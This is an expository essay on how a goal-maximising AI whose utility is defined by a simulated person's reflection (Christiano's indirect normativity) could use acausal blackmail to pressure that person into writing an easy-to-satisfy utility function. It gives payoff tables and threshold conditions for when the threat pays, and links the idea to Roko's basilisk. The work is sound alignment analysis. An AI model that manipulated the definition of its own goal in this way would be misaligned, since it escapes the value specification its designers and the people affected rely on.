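# Acausal trade and blackmail between an expected-utility maximiser and a simulated agent in its utility function

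## A goal defined by what a simulated person decides

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot communicate, in which each does something for the other because it predicts that the other will do the same. Acausal blackmail is the hostile version, in which one agent predicts the other's threat and gives in to it. Both ideas come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Since 2012 they have also figured in an argument about how to give a powerful artificial intelligence its goal. The argument concerns a design in which the AI is told to maximise whatever a certain simulated person would say is good after very long reflection, instead of being given a list of values. The person is only part of the goal's definition and exchanges no messages with the AI. If the person thinks about the AI while deciding, however, the AI might gain by committing in advance to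 punish or reward the decision.

The *maximiser* (M) is the agent in the real world. The *simulated person* (H) is the person or group whose hypothetical deliberation is part of M's goal. The *goal definition* is the whole computation, including the simulation of H, that produces M's utility.

### Utility, commitment and acausal influence

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows which outcome its actions will lead to, so it multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected utility. For example, an action with equal chances of leading to an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0.4 has an expected utility of 0.7. An expected-utility maximiser looks for the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy is a full plan that covers every situation, including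 those that never arise.

Situations that never arise matter because agents can commit to how they would act in them. A commitment is a policy that an agent fixes in advance and carries out even when doing so leaves it worse off at the time. For example, a landlord might resolve to sue every tenant who falls behind on rent, even when the suit costs more than the rent owed. The landlord hopes never to sue, because the policy can only help if tenants learn of it and pay on time.

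Influence is *acausal* when one agent's choice depends on another's policy through reasoning or simulation, with no signal passing between them. The landlord's resolve influences the tenants causally, because they learn of it by ordinary means such as a letter. By contrast, two copies of one program running on unconnected machines give the same answer to the same question. Neither answer causes the other, but whoever decides what the program does decides both. According to *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on agreement between agents without a causal channel, writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other is more efficient than full simulation, because nested arguments avoid the endless regress of A simulating B simulating A.

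### Christiano's construction of 2012

Writing down human values directly is hard, and a powerful agent with a slightly wrong list could do great damage. Indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is an attempt to avoid writing such a list. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

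As a slogan, this is too vague to give to a machine. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a more exact version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). He thought it was, as far as he knew, the first precise specification of a goal to clear a "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it without caveats would not obviously end in disaster, though he did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. When he announced the essay, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition allowed people to state their objections precisely.

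The construction has four parts.

1. **A model of one person.** The definition begins with a mathematical model of a single human brain: a function that fixes what this person would think and do in response to any experience.
2. **An idealised environment.** The model then goes into a hypothetical setting with very powerful computers and time for centuries of reflection. Since the setting is imaginary, generosity costs nothing.
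3. **An output.** At the end H delivers a result, and the definition sets the utility U equal to it.
4. **An agent that reasons about U.** M receives the definition as its goal. It cannot run the computation, which would take far too long, and has to work out what the result probably is.

M could reason about U without being able to compute it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on Bostrom's and Christiano's proposals, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number has a short, exact definition, and although nobody will ever count the primes, the prime number theorem gives a close approximation, and the number has roughly 4 × 10^29 decimal digits. Similarly, M could infer that centuries of reflection are unlikely to lead H to favour human extinction, and that H will probably want M to keep its options open until M understands the goal better.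 Early on, while still weak, M could improve its guesses by watching or questioning living people, since H is a model of one of them.

Participants in the online discussion that followed the essay questioned whether an AI would reason this way. They asked how clever H had to be for the scheme to work, and whether an agent that draws conclusions from its physical surroundings could also draw them about an abstract piece of mathematics. One feared that M might find no shortcut for evaluating H and would consume the universe for the computing power to do it exactly.

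For the first part, a natural way to specify a person mathematically is to take the shortest program that reproduces the person's recorded behaviour. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had warned against this a year earlier. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a human being may essentially be that description, which isolates nothing about the human. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* discusses at length a different problem with coarser models, that every simplification is a decision about ethics. For example, hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of what lets people sympathise with one another. The length of the deliberation is another such choice, and few people have any intuition about how many centuries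 are right.

These criticisms concern whether H's verdict should guide an AI even if nothing interfered with H. They are serious, but the argument about blackmail does not depend on them. According to that argument, M has a motive to interfere with H, even if H would describe the good correctly when left alone.

### One number and two ways to raise it

That motive comes from a technical feature of the definition. Utility functions usually take an argument. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano writes the familiar aim as maximising 𝔼U(*w*), where *w* is the way the world turns out. In the 2012 construction, U takes no argument and is a complete computation that returns a single number, like a program that counts the primes below a million.

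M can affect this number through what H writes, even though the number is defined mathematically and no effort could raise, for example, the number of primes below a million (78,498). After the centuries of reflection, H can write down a mathematical description of the real world, including M, together with a function that scores how that world goes. The goal definition evaluates the score, and the score is the number. Because the description contains M, explicitly or by implication, the number depends on what M does. If M cures diseases and keeps the peace, the computation yields a higher result than if M did less.

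So M influences its own utility acausally even when everything works as intended. The cured patients have no causal effect on the result of a computation that nobody has carried out. This makes the objection harder to dismiss, because a designer who rejects all acausal influence as nonsense also rules out the means by which M was meant to pursue its goal.

Now suppose that H can write either of two functions. The *faithful function* (V) states what H really values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *easy function* (E) returns 1 whatever happens. Let *p* be the probability that H writes E, given M's policy, and let *v* be the expected value of V, under the same policy, in the case where H writes V. Then

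expected utility = (1 − *p*) × *v* + *p* × 1.

M can raise this sum by raising *v*, which means making the world better by H's standards, as the designers intended. M can also raise it by raising *p*. The formula gives M no reason to prefer the first method, because only the sum counts.

Suppose H is certain to write V, and the best M can do for the world scores 0.8. M's expected utility is then 0.8. If some policy left the world just as good but gave H an even chance of writing E, M's expected utility would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. If H were certain to write E, it would be 1, whatever state M left the world in. With *v* at 0.8, expected utility is 0.8 + 0.2*p*, so M can gain at most 0.2 by influencing H, which is the difference between its best score under V and the maximum of 1. A maximiser that could bring the world close to perfection would have less to gain, but it would still pursue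 that gain if it had to give up nothing to get it.

This temptation is unusual because agents with fixed goals normally protect them. An agent whose goal is V would refuse a pill that replaced V with E, because after taking it the agent would stop caring how the world goes, which is a bad outcome by the standard of V. M's goal, however, is the number, and V is only what H will probably write. M is like a student who wants only a high mark. Such a student will study if the examiner is strict, but has no objection to a lenient one.

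Something similar can happen without any exotic decision theory. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) considers agents that learn their values during development. Such an agent may find that it can steer the learning towards values that are easy to satisfy, for instance by bribing or threatening the person it asks. Armstrong worked out conditions under which this is an issue for some types of agent, and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. In that setting the agent and the person share a world, so the bribe is an ordinary causal interaction that a third party might notice. M, by contrast, can send H nothing, and H cannot observe whether M keeps its word. M could raise *p* only through what H works out about M's policy, and whether that can make a difference depends on which decision theory is correct.

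### The objection in 2012 and 2013

People noticed the problem almost at once when the essay was discussed on LessWrong, a forum for questions of rationality and AI risk. One participant pointed out that the hypothetical process probably outputs just a number that the AI then tries to control, rather than a description of a goal. Another liked this as a tidy answer to the puzzle of what a utility function should range over, but then saw that the AI might use acausal control to make the hypothetical human produce a definition that is easy to maximise. On further thought, the same commenter called this a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of object the human is supposed to output.

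The second thought goes further than the first and appears to be right, with a condition. In a changed design, H hands over a function instead of a number, and M is told to maximise that function. M does not know for certain which function it is, so it has to weigh V and E by their probabilities. If it lets those probabilities vary with its own policy, it arrives at the same sum as before. The change of format helps only if M treats the probabilities as fixed, which the format does not require.

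The reply in 2012 was that M should control the utility *value*, by acting well in the world, but not the simulated researchers who prepare the *definition* of that value. The design should prevent M from controlling them by keeping anything from M out of their simulation. This distinction is useful, and most later thinking about the problem needs it. But another participant doubted that H would respect it, because H is writing instructions for M and will want to know how M would act on them. Once H understands enough theory to do so safely, or believes so, H may simulate M in part or reason about what M would do under each of several possible definitions. On this view, the separation is a precaution that H can drop and has practical reasons to drop. If H drops it, H begins to reason about M's policy, which is what M needs to influence H.

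Nobody in that exchange explained how M would exert its control. The word "blackmail" entered the discussion indirectly the following year. A 2013 LessWrong post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, announced a new argument, X, against Christiano's approach and reported that Christiano had discussed it with the post's author and agreed that it was serious. The author did not say what X was, because it relied on "basilisks", ideas that supposedly endanger whoever thinks them through, and the forum did not allow discussion of them. (The name comes from Roko's basilisk, a scenario in which a future AI punishes people who foresaw it and did not help.) The author said that readers who knew both Christiano's approach and basilisks could work out X in about five minutes, since there was only one obvious way to combine them. The post ended by asking Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder,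 to reconsider the secrecy, because somebody might have found X sooner with more open discussion.

The usual account of X is therefore a reconstruction. In it, M commits itself to treating the world badly if H writes V, or well if H writes E. H foresees this by reasoning about M, and so writes E. The evidence for this reconstruction is indirect but fairly good. The comments under *An argument against indirect normativity* list indirect normativity, Roko's basilisk and updateless decision theory as the three prerequisites for working out X. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. Others in the thread discuss blackmail openly, and the 2012 comment had already given the motive. The author may still have had a different or more elaborate mechanism in mind. Christiano agreed with whatever the author told him in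 private, so nobody can cite his agreement as an endorsement of each step in the later versions.

The first readers disagreed about how much X mattered. One had thought of it while reading the original essay and had assumed that Christiano knew. Another found a more general form of it, but judged it too speculative to be the biggest problem with this proposal. A third was working on a variant in which human researchers are the simulated party, and could not see how X would arise there. This commenter argued that H could notice any difficulty during the deliberation that people notice today, and could refuse to bargain until it was ready, so only a problem that nobody can ever solve would count against the design. Yudkowsky answered that blackmail threatens many kinds of AI, whether or not they use indirect normativity.

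The third commenter's point is a strong reply to the worry that H might make a mistake through haste or ignorance, but a weaker one to the worry that a threat might work *because* H understands it. More time and better tools help H to see M's policy more clearly, and if that gives H a reason to comply, centuries more reflection won't protect H. Whether the danger is a mistake or a threat of this kind depends on how a well-informed H ought to respond to a threat, and in 2013 no one in the thread claimed to have a settled theory of that.

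### The definition in the report of 2021

Christiano later returned to indirect normativity with a different construction in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which is the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows, including things its overseers cannot check. Asked why the report defined utility in a new way, he explained that the earlier definition was meant to be precise in the sense of being code that would output the utility value if someone ran it for a very, very long time. He mainly worried that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about so abstract a definition. A lesser worry was that the definition relied on hypothetical humans very unlike any who exist, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least conclusions different from ours.

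The newer construction replaces the isolated thinker with a chain of people in possible futures. A person living now delegates judgement to a person in a possible future, who is safe under the AI's protection and may delegate further. The utility of what the AI does today depends on what the people along the chain would say. To estimate it, the AI needs only easy predictions about human beings and predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI should be able to make anyway. It no longer has to predict what centuries of thought inside a piece of pure mathematics would conclude.

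Christiano did not give blackmail as a reason for the change, but one feature of the new design is relevant to it. He wrote that the people in the chain would ideally be indistinguishable from real people, so that none of them concludes that they must be one of the humans responsible for working out the utility function. The H of 2012 knows they have this role, which gives them an obvious reason to think about the agent waiting for the answer. Someone who believes they are leading an ordinary life, and is only saying what they hope their own future will hold, has much less reason to ask how a maximiser elsewhere would respond.

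Christiano doubted that the ideal was fully attainable. People far along the chain may become wiser and realise that something in their past went wrong, for example that their AI failed early on to secure resources for them. If they reported this honestly, the AI would choose a different course, and their own world would never come about. If they suspect this, they may prefer to say that all is well. He thought that other ways of defining human values had similar problems that were at least as bad, and that those which seemed to avoid them did so by leaving "values" vague.

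## How the maximiser's choice can bear on a person it never contacts

Whether M can affect what H writes without sending H a message depends on how an agent should work out the consequences of its choice. Decision theorists disagree about this, and they usually explain the disagreement with a puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The predictor has since gone away.

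Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an action by what it would cause. Taking a box cannot make money appear in it, so the probability that the opaque box is full, *q*, is the same for both actions. The opaque box alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so causal agents nearly always find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000.

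Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an action by how good it would be to learn that she had taken it. If she learned that she had taken one box, she would have a 99% chance of the million, worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Learning that she had taken both would lower that chance to 1%, for an expected total of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue for a third theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed procedure that leads from beliefs and goals to a choice. She asks which output would have the best results. The predictor made the forecast by working out the same function, so if its output is "one box", the million is probably there. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes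 one box.

The evidential and functional agents agree here for different reasons. An evidential agent counts every correlation between her action and the world, while a functional agent counts only what depends on the output of her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although no signal passes between them, because both results depend on the same sum. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that match has no such explanation, and buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

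Counting every correlation can cost an evidential agent money. In a case called XOR blackmail, a householder hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. An evidential agent who gets the letter reasons that paying would prove the house is sound, so she pays. A causal agent refuses. A functional agent also refuses, because her choice doesn't affect whether the house has termites. People who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse, and they also lose $1,000 whenever their house is sound.

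### Two ways for M to calculate

M faces a choice like the one in Newcomb's problem, with H's written verdict in place of the contents of the box. M can calculate its expected utility in two ways.

In the *fixed-output calculation*, H's verdict *h* is a fact that M does not know but cannot change. M gives each possible verdict a probability P(*h*) and chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

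Σ P(*h*) × *u*ₕ(outcome of *a*),

where *u*ₕ is the utility function that H hands over if the verdict is *h*. M may revise these probabilities when it learns something about H, but its own choice does not alter them.

In the *policy-dependent calculation*, the verdict is H(π), a function of M's policy π, because H thinks about M before writing. M chooses the policy with the highest value of

*u*_H(π)(outcome of π).

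If M is unsure how H would respond to policy π, it averages over the possible responses, using weights that depend on π.

Some invented figures show the difference. As before, the best that M can do for the world scores 0.8 under the faithful function V, and the easy function E always returns 1. M considers two policies. The *steady policy* is to do its best for the world whatever H writes. The *conditional policy* is to do so if H writes E, but to let the world decline to a score of 0.2 if H writes V. Suppose H has a 10% chance of writing E if M follows the steady policy and a 90% chance if M follows the conditional one.

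| | Fixed-output calculation | Policy-dependent calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that H writes E | 0.1 under either policy | 0.1 if M is steady, 0.9 if M is conditional |
| Steady policy | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 |
| Conditional policy | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92 |
| M's choice | steady | conditional |

The result in the left-hand column does not depend on these particular figures. When the probability of E is fixed, E adds the same amount to every policy's total, so M can do better only by raising the world's score under V. A maximiser that calculates this way has no reason to care what H thinks of it. In the right-hand column, M can gain by changing the probability of E, and here it accepts a policy that would be very bad for the world if H held out.

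Under causal decision theory, M uses the fixed-output calculation, provided that H supplies a function for scoring M's actions. A strictly causal M would find all actions equally good under the 2012 goal, because that goal is a single number that no action can cause to change. Under functional decision theory, M uses the policy-dependent calculation, because H's verdict depends on what H works out about M's decision procedure.

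An evidential M also lets the probabilities vary with its policy. Where H's reasoning about M is the only link between the two, it arrives at the same figures as a functional M, but it may find other links. Suppose that careless developers tend to build maximisers that neglect the world, and also tend to pick simulated people who write E out of laziness. An evidential M could then treat its own neglect as favourable evidence about H, even if H never thought about M. A functional M would ignore this correlation. Keeping H from thinking about M would therefore remove a functional M's motive for neglect, but might leave an evidential M with some. The danger shrinks if M already knows its own code and its makers well, because it then learns little more about them from its choice.

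The theories also differ once M has worked out what H wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver offers to rescue a hitchhiker dying in the desert if he will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he means it. Once in the city, a causal or evidential agent gains nothing by paying. If he knows this about himself, he cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves him behind. A functional agent pays, because the driver rescues agents whose decision procedure leads them to pay. For this reason the literature treats functional and updateless decision theory as closely related, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory in which the agent chooses whole policies.

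M is in the hitchhiker's position if it adopts the conditional policy and then concludes that H wrote V. Letting the world decline would now give it 0.2, and relenting would give it 0.8. A causal or evidential M relents, and H can foresee this. An evidential M could avoid this by binding itself early, while it is still uncertain about H's verdict, but a causal M could not. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes the forecast, because her commitment would cause the million to be there. But H's deliberation does not happen after anything in M's world, so no commitment M makes, however early, causes what H writes.

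### Whether such influence is real

The case for acausal influence is easiest to see with two identical agents. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who must choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who follows causal decision theory defects, because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000. But if the two reason alike, they cannot choose differently, so the agent is weighing outcomes that cannot happen.

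Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent who follows causal decision theory and expects to meet such problems would, by that theory's own standard, want to change how she decides. Some defenders of the theory accept this. They think a predictor can reward irrational people, so it is unsurprising when rational people end up poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, however she reaches that decision.

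The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being blackmailed over a ruinous secret, when paying $1 once would end the matter for good. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, because agents who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane because it is too late to avoid the blackmail. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also disputes the claim that functional agents do better, since they meet fewer blackmailers but someone who is already facing one does better by paying.

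Another of his cases involves no prediction or threat. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values his own existence and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended childlessness, he would probably never have been born. The theory therefore requires him to have children and be miserable. On this reading, two people's choices are dependent whenever they use the same procedure, which seems too broad.

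The objection most relevant to M concerns H(π). To compare policies, M has to ask what H would write if M's procedure produced a policy that it does not in fact produce. But the output of a fixed function on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so M is asking what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. By that standard, H would write both V and E in response to every policy that M rejects. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and say that working out these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They answer that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory.

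This gap makes it hard to predict exactly what a functional M would do, but it does not make M safe, because M could act on a rough method of answering the question before anyone had found a rigorous one. The philosophical dispute is about how agents *should* choose, but M's conduct depends on the decision theory it actually follows, even if that theory is mistaken. A causal M would leave H alone, while a functional M might try to influence H even if Schwarz were right.

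A designer might prefer to leave the choice of theory open. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suggested defining the value of an action, rather than of a world, as how good he would judge it after idealised reflection. The reflection could then settle questions of decision theory, and M would behave sensibly in the meantime because it would be uncertain about the answer. He was not sure that the approach would work with the internal structure of real AI systems. M must also calculate an expectation over the possible results of the reflection. To do so, it must either hold the probabilities of those results fixed or let them vary with its policy, before it can use the reflection's answer.

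### What the policy-dependent calculation requires

Even a functional M cannot gain by influencing H unless H's verdict varies with M's policy. This requires H to think about M accurately enough that a change in M's policy would change H's opinion of it. H must also care what M does, and M must be able to tell that H thinks about it this accurately.

If H never thinks about M, H writes the same thing whatever policy π M adopts, so H(π) is constant and the policy-dependent calculation gives the same answer as the fixed-output one. A functional M would then have no reason to use the conditional policy. But H has practical reasons to think about M, and hiding M from H would make H's task harder, because a good instruction for one kind of agent may be a bad one for another.

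The condition on H's accuracy is more demanding. Suppose H judges correctly with probability *r* whether M is steady or conditional, and writes E with probability 0.9 after concluding that M is conditional and 0.1 after concluding that it is steady. M's expected utility is 0.28 + 0.64*r* under the conditional policy and 0.98 − 0.16*r* under the steady one, so the conditional policy is better only if *r* is above 0.875. If H were guessing, with *r* at 0.5, the conditional policy would give M 0.60 and the steady one 0.90. The threshold in Newcomb's problem is only 50.05%, because the million is so much larger than the thousand that the agent gives up. M stands to lose more than it can gain, so it needs H to distinguish its policies reliably.

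We can use the same figures to answer the common objection that M gains nothing by carrying out such a threat after it has failed. M would prefer H to believe in the conditional policy while M secretly followed the steady one. This may work if H is a poor judge of M's policy, and M then has no reason to commit itself to anything. But an H who judges well will believe in the conditional policy only if M actually follows it.

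H could plausibly judge that well, given centuries to think and enormous computers. But H begins as the model of a person who may never have seen M's code, and it has to work out which maximiser is waiting for its verdict. We can only guess whether centuries of thought would be enough, though designers who trust H to settle the future of the world cannot easily assume that H would be bad at this.

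M has to predict how H would respond to policies that M may never adopt, which is harder than pursuing the goal in the ordinary way. M needs only a rough knowledge of people to see that H would probably object to human extinction, but to see that H would write E under one policy and V under another, it needs to know how H reasons about decision theory after centuries of study. There may therefore be a stage at which M can pursue the goal competently but cannot exploit it. The definition does not prevent M from passing that stage as it becomes more capable.

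The designers supply an H who cares about what M does, even though H lives in an imaginary setting, will never see the real world, and would not be hurt if it went badly. They need H to care because V scores the real world, and an H indifferent to that world would be useless as a source of M's goal.

H does not need an unusual decision theory to give in. It is enough for H to take M's policy as given, treat the verdict as settling what M will pursue, and see that writing E would lead to a better world. In the comments under *An argument against indirect normativity*, Yudkowsky noted that blackmail also threatens causal agents when they meet others who can make credible commitments. Strictly speaking, H's verdict does not cause anything in M's world, so an H who counted only causal effects would have no reason to prefer one verdict over another and could not do the job.

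H can work out what M demands without receiving any message, because H knows M's goal and has a part in defining it. M wants the result of the computation to be high, and H can deduce from this alone that M would welcome a function that is easy to satisfy. H still has to find out whether M would really punish a refusal. In most stories about blackmail by a distant intelligence, the person who imagines such a being has no way to learn what it wants, and if it did send hints, its influence would be causal.

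### Roko's basilisk and ordinary people

Roko's basilisk, named after the LessWrong user who proposed it, applies this kind of reasoning to living people. A future AI would benefit from having been built sooner, so it might adopt a policy of punishing everyone who foresaw it and did not help to build it, perhaps by simulating them and making the simulations suffer. Someone alive today who works out this policy might help in order to avoid the punishment. The policy would then have influenced events before the AI existed, even though the AI cannot act on the past. According to this argument, people who have never thought about the matter are safe, because the policy cannot affect what they do.

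Ordinary people care about being punished, and readers of the story have thought about such an AI, but they cannot model it accurately. They know neither its code nor its goals, and would imagine the same thing whether or not the real AI intended to punish anyone. In terms of the figures above, *r* is about 0.5, and a policy of punishment would use up the AI's resources without changing anyone's mind. The AI could easily work this out, since it would know how little people in the past understood about it, and so it would have no reason to punish them.

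Ordinary people also cannot tell what is being demanded of them, whereas H has only one maximiser to consider. A commenter in the online discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* points out that one can imagine any number of beings that might punish people for failing to pursue any number of goals, and that no one can satisfy them all. Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists, has the same problem because it does not settle which god to believe in.

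The post that opened that discussion offers an argument meant to work without accurate modelling, which is that the reader may already be one of the simulations. It assumes that one person in ten thousand ever wonders about the basilisk in the ordinary world, while nearly everyone does in a universe full of simulations made for the purpose. Finding oneself wondering about it therefore favours the simulated universe by 10,000 to 1. That factor multiplies the prior odds, so someone who initially gave the simulated universe a chance of one in a billion should raise it only to about one in a hundred thousand, and would still have no idea which of the possible punishers to obey. The post's author later conceded that the argument might also fail because exactly one observer in either universe is the person asking, and on that way of counting, the fact that they are asking is no evidence for either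 universe.

A commenter under *An argument against indirect normativity* could usually persuade people who came to them worried about the basilisk not to worry. But when an idea for an AI seemed to suffer from basilisks, the commenter hoped that nobody would build it.

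## The threat, the offer and their payoffs

Before anyone applied the idea of blackmail to Christiano's goal definition, LessWrong already had a model of blackmail between agents that can make commitments. Yudkowsky presented it at a workshop on decision theory, and Armstrong wrote up his own understanding of it in *The Blackmail Equation*. In the 2013 thread under *An argument against indirect normativity*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been the first to put the issue into an equation, apparently referring to this work.

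### The baron and the countess

A baron and a countess have had an affair, and the baron threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. Exposure would reduce each one's utility by 100 units, and payment would move 10 units from her to him. In each cell, the baron's payoff comes first.

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

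The baron acts after the countess, so he can choose one of four tactics, each of which sets a response to each of her two options. If the countess knows which tactic he has adopted, she chooses the option that leaves her best off.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | stay silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | do not pay | −100, −100 |
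| Not-a-word | stay silent | stay silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | stay silent | reveal | pay | 10, −10 |

Blackmail is the only tactic that leaves the baron with more than 0, because it is the only one under which the countess benefits from paying. Paying reduces her loss from 100 to 10.

To choose a tactic, the baron has to predict the countess, who is predicting him, which could lead to an endless regress. He avoids this by assuming, for each of his four tactics, that she knows he has adopted it, and working out her reply. He then compares the four results.

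The baron would lose 100 units from exposure, but this does not affect the comparison, because she pays and he never has to reveal anything. Armstrong points out that the baron could add any harm to himself to the threat, such as burning down his own palace, without changing the outcome. This holds only if her reply is certain. If she might refuse, the baron stands to gain 10 or lose 100, so the threat is worth making only if he is at least about 91% sure that she will pay.

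The model requires the baron to decide after the countess, so that he can respond to her choice and she cannot respond to his. He must also be able to commit himself to a tactic, and she must believe that he has done so. Armstrong restates these conditions for two computer programs that can read each other's source code. The countess's program treats the baron's tactic as fixed and picks the better of paying and not paying. The baron's program accounts for this by trying each tactic on her program before choosing one.

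Yudkowsky called the baron's position a *superior epistemic vantage*. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the agent. Two agents cannot both have this advantage over each other, because each would have to treat the other's tactic as settled while the other was still adjusting it.

The model explains why a countess who reasons this way will pay, but she may not have to reason this way. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that she could simply decide not to pay, whatever the baron did, and he thought the most likely solution was to respond to offers but not to threats. Another commenter complained that Armstrong had assumed away the hard part, since it is extremely difficult to commit credibly to something one would clearly rather not do.

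### The same game between M and H

In the argument about indirect normativity, M plays the baron and H plays the countess. M works out what H wrote before acting in the real world, so it can make its actions depend on H's verdict. H deliberates without ever learning what M did. M commits itself by adopting a policy, and H will believe the commitment if H reasons about M well enough.

The figures in this example are invented. H writes either V or E. M can then *serve* V, which gives the world a score of 0.8, *neglect* V, which gives it 0.3, or *harm* V, which gives it 0. M's payoff is the value of whichever function H wrote. H's payoff is always the score under V, because V states what H cares about. M's payoff is listed first.

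| | M serves V | M neglects V | M harms V |
|---|---|---|---|
| H writes V | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| H writes E | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |

If H writes V, H and M always get the same payoff, because V is then M's goal. If H writes E, M gets 1 whatever it does, so its actions affect only H's payoff.

Suppose first that M makes no threat. M serves V if H writes V. If H writes E, M has no reason to do anything for the world, so we can assume it neglects V. H gets 0.8 from writing V and 0.3 from writing E, so H writes V, and M also gets 0.8.

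Now suppose that M adopts the policy "harm after V, neglect after E". If H yields and writes E, M gets 1 and H gets 0.3. If H refuses and writes V, M carries out the threat and both get 0. The only change from the first case is what M would do after V, and H never writes V if it yields.

M may also misjudge what H wrote. Let *k* be the probability that M gets it right. H then expects 0.3*k* from writing E and 0.3(1 − *k*) from writing V, since M will sometimes mistake V for E and merely neglect the world. H still does better by writing E if *k* is above one half, but at *k* = 0.6 the difference is only 0.06. H therefore has little reason to comply if M is bad at working out what H wrote.

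### How sure M has to be

Let *y* be the probability that H yields to the threat. M then expects *y* × 1 + (1 − *y*) × 0 = *y* from threatening, and it can get 0.8 by serving V. Threatening is better for M only if *y* is above 0.8.

More generally, if the best that M can do for the world scores *s*, and M threatens to bring the score down to *t*, the threat pays only if

*y* > (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

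M needs less certainty for a milder threat. If it threatened to let the world's score fall to 0.2, the threshold would be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and H would still do slightly better by yielding. But if M only threatened to neglect V, H would get 0.3 either way and have no reason to yield. M needs more certainty if it is good at improving the world. An M that could reach 0.95 would have to be 95% sure that H would yield before it threatened to bring the score to 0, because it would have little to gain and much to lose.

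These are poor terms for a blackmailer. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, describes Alice and Bob, who have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. By the same reasoning as before, she needs only a one-in-three chance that he will pay to break even.

According to the essay, a threat works well if the threatener can gain a lot compared with what it can lose, the victim can gain little by refusing compared with what it can lose, and carrying out the threat hurts the victim much more than the threatener. Alice's threat meets all three conditions. She could gain $1,000 or lose $500. If Bob refused, he could save $1,000 or lose another $9,000, and the button would cost him 20 times as much as it would cost her. M's threat meets none of the conditions. M could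 gain 0.2 or lose 0.8. If H refused, it could save 0.5 if M backed down or lose another 0.3 if M did not. Carrying out the threat would hurt M as much as H, because they have the same payoff after V.

M might threaten anyway, because the choice ultimately depends on whether *y* is above the threshold. Unlike Alice, who can act on a guess about Bob, M would have to be right about H. It may be, since it can reason about H from a mathematical definition.

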